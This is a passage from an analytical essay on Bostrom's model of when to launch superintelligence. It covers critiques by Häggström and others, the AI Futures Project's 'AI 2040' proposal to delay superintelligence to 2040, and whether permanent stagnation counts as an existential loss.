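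Bostrom's argument therefore rests mainly on individual deaths. He mentions other threats to civilisation, but his recommendation would hardly change without them. Individual deaths need not end civilisation, which has outlasted everyone who was alive in 1850. If the aim is only to keep civilisation going, and the background risk to it is zero, people should wait for as long as safety research makes any progress.

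Longer waits make sense in some of his other cases. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. People may also care less about benefits in the distant future, and few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. In one version, allowing for this dislike of risk changes the best choice at an initial risk of 20% from launching immediately to waiting about a year, when the risk is still almost 18%.

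Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they use it fully. They could then test that system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and it could help with the research. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% for the five years after that and 2% from then on. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which about halves it.

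He also asks whether people should hurry to reach that stage. Suppose getting there would normally take five years, during which safety research would lower the risk by 5% a year. The best course in his model, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to skip those five years if possible and then pause for 1.3 years.

Under the same schedule, the best plan is different if the aim is to prevent civilisational failure. With h at 0.2%, the best pause is 6.3 years instead of 1.3. Using the first five years for research also raises the chance of success from about 91% to 92%, so there is no reason to skip them. With h at 1%, Bostrom's plan is better, with a chance of success of about 88% compared with 86%. So "slow to berth" remains good advice for either aim, but "swift to harbor" requires a background risk well above most of the estimates for ordinary years.

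### Objections and replies

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who were central to his earlier work. Bostrom says so openly, but Häggström replies that a researcher is still responsible for what he publishes now and what he postpones. Häggström also dreads policymakers taking the results literally.

Häggström also doubts that the model describes what living people want. Many care about what happens after their deaths, and he guesses that most would turn down a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. Neither he nor Bostrom offers survey evidence on whether people would accept that trade.

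Häggström's other complaint is about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should approve before anybody takes such a risk, though he does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, but it does show why agreement would be difficult, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one. A delay would also leave some people worse off without their agreement, though most of us judge killing somebody more harshly than failing to save them.

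In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that the paper's moral assumptions determine its answer before any modelling, because if only people alive now matter, and only AI can let them live for centuries, they should obviously gamble on it. Bostrom replied that the subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", makes this restriction clear. He added that voters and governments give little weight to people in future millennia, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it.

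The critic accepted that people care less about the future than about themselves, but pointed out that they still care whether humanity dies out. Even politicians with no interest in distant millennia would be horrified if everyone became infertile. This seems right, and it lengthens the best wait considerably. In the case where Bostrom's best wait is eight months, it becomes about six years if h is 0.2% and the planner values the survival of civilisation as much as a 1,400-year life for everyone now alive. A planner who valued civilisation more highly would wait longer.

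Another participant cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Many more found it uniquely bad when told to consider the long-term consequences. It is therefore hard to say how much weight a government should give the future if it simply wants to follow public opinion.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The 97% figure shows only when life expectancy would rise, not that he considers such a risk acceptable. But he also calls surgery the appropriate comparison without adding that this holds only if one ignores future generations. Readers who missed that restriction could easily take the comparison as advice.

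### The case for waiting until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project argued for delay in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, called Plan A, not a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings.

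Under the plan described in Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. By the project's estimate, they could find 98.5% of those. They would move the chips to data centres that each side can inspect. From the early 2030s, companies would train stronger models under a limit that rises at the same pace in both countries.

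In the mid-2030s the companies stop at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people. They keep these systems in guarded data centres, where other AIs and human staff monitor them. They use the systems to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. The systems also do most of the world's office work and cure diseases, so the delay does not postpone all the benefits. An intelligence explosion follows around 2040.

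By the formula above, a ten-year delay needs little safety progress to be worthwhile. If h is 0.2% and the transition risk starts at 20%, the delay is worthwhile if it brings that risk below 18.4%. If h is 1%, it must bring the risk below 11.6%. Safety research that removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year would cut it from 20% to about 7% in ten years, which is enough in both cases.

Curing diseases during the pause would also weaken Bostrom's reason for hurrying. He found that if the death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch, the best pause for an initial risk of 50% would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years. But he doubts that medicine would improve so quickly, because clinical trials take years and new treatments take even longer to reach most of the world.

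Alexander does not think the delay should last much longer than a couple of decades. His main worry is that the agreement would collapse, as arms control treaties have. A country might also use hidden chips to start its own intelligence explosion, which the project calculates would take more than a decade with the missing 1.5%. And as chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous system, which would make inspections almost useless.

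He adds that the longer people work on AI safety, the more the risk from AI falls and the more the risk rises from everything else, such as nuclear war, engineered plagues and falling birth rates, until the two "meet in the middle". The main scenario leaves this out. He thinks the meeting point is decades away, not centuries.

The timing model gives roughly that result, but the best time to stop waiting is later than the point where the two risks are equal. With a background risk (h) of 0.2% a year, the chance of having failed during the wait equals the remaining transition risk after about 18 years. Another five years of waiting would still help, because each of them lowers the transition risk by more than it adds in background risk. Waiting stops helping once a further year would add as much background risk as it removes in transition risk.

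The weakest part of Plan A is the politics. Alexander says the scenario assumes that the United States makes good decisions but requires China to behave believably. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought a government convinced of the danger would take over the AI companies instead of leaving them in private hands. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, have also criticised the plan, though Kokotajlo told the outlet that "we're not exactly de-growthers".

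Bostrom lists many ways a badly run pause could make matters worse. AI development might move to less cautious countries or into secret military programmes. Algorithms might keep improving, making progress dangerously fast once the pause ended. Governments might build up oppressive powers to enforce the pause, or a temporary pause might become a permanent ban. He is less worried about a leading company pausing to use its lead for safety work, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. With leads of only a few months, though, it would be very short.

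His warnings are partly reasons to design an agreement carefully. Plan A's inspections and target date address some of them, but not the danger that one country withdraws halfway through. If a deal held for three years and then collapsed into a more hostile race, h could be higher than if nobody had tried.

### Whether never having an explosion would be a loss

All of this assumes that missing the intelligence explosion would be bad. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom defined existential risk as the danger of extinction, or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential for desirable future development. This includes permanent stagnation, so by his definition missing the explosion could be an existential catastrophe.

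The reason is how much humanity would miss. *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* includes his calculation that the resources of the observable universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ human lives of a hundred years each, as computer emulations, if there is no other civilisation in it. If humanity stayed on Earth for ever, nearly all of those lives would never exist, however well people on Earth lived.

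On this view permanence matters much more than speed. In 2003 Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the future could last a billion years, that delay would take up only about 1% of it. The definition does not require an explosion either. Bostrom is concerned with a civilisation never fulfilling its potential by any route, and one that improved its technology slowly and safely over ten thousand years could still fulfil it.

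Some writers reject the definition. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised what they called a "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, in which the study of how to avoid disaster assumes a particular vision of a good future, with advanced technology and vast numbers of people. Someone who doesn't share that vision could see Vinge's golden age, with three billion people living comfortably and no superintelligence, as a success.

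Many philosophers also deny that people who never come into existence lose anything. On that view, the 10⁵⁸ possible lives don't count, and stagnation harms only the people who live through it. According to the 2026 argument, they would lose a great deal, because a superintelligence might have saved them from ageing.

Others might answer that seventy or so good years are enough, a position Bostrom calls the "full cup". He suspects that extra years seem unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a cure for ageing would change. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients clearly valued staying alive, but the study doesn't show whether anyone would value a thousandth year as much, or would risk everybody's life to have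 it.

A less ambitious reason to regard permanent stagnation as a loss is that a civilisation which stops developing still has nuclear weapons and still knows how to make plagues. If h stays at 0.2%, the civilisation will last 500 years on average, and its golden age will end in the kind of disaster that even critics of Bostrom's definition want to prevent.

That argument would fail if people found another way to make the world safe. If they abolished nuclear weapons, controlled dangerous biology and brought h down to one in 87,000 a year, civilisation's expected lifetime would be 87,000 years, even without superintelligence. That rate is the upper limit on natural extinction risk suggested by humanity's long survival. But nobody has shown how to maintain such safeguards for even a few centuries.
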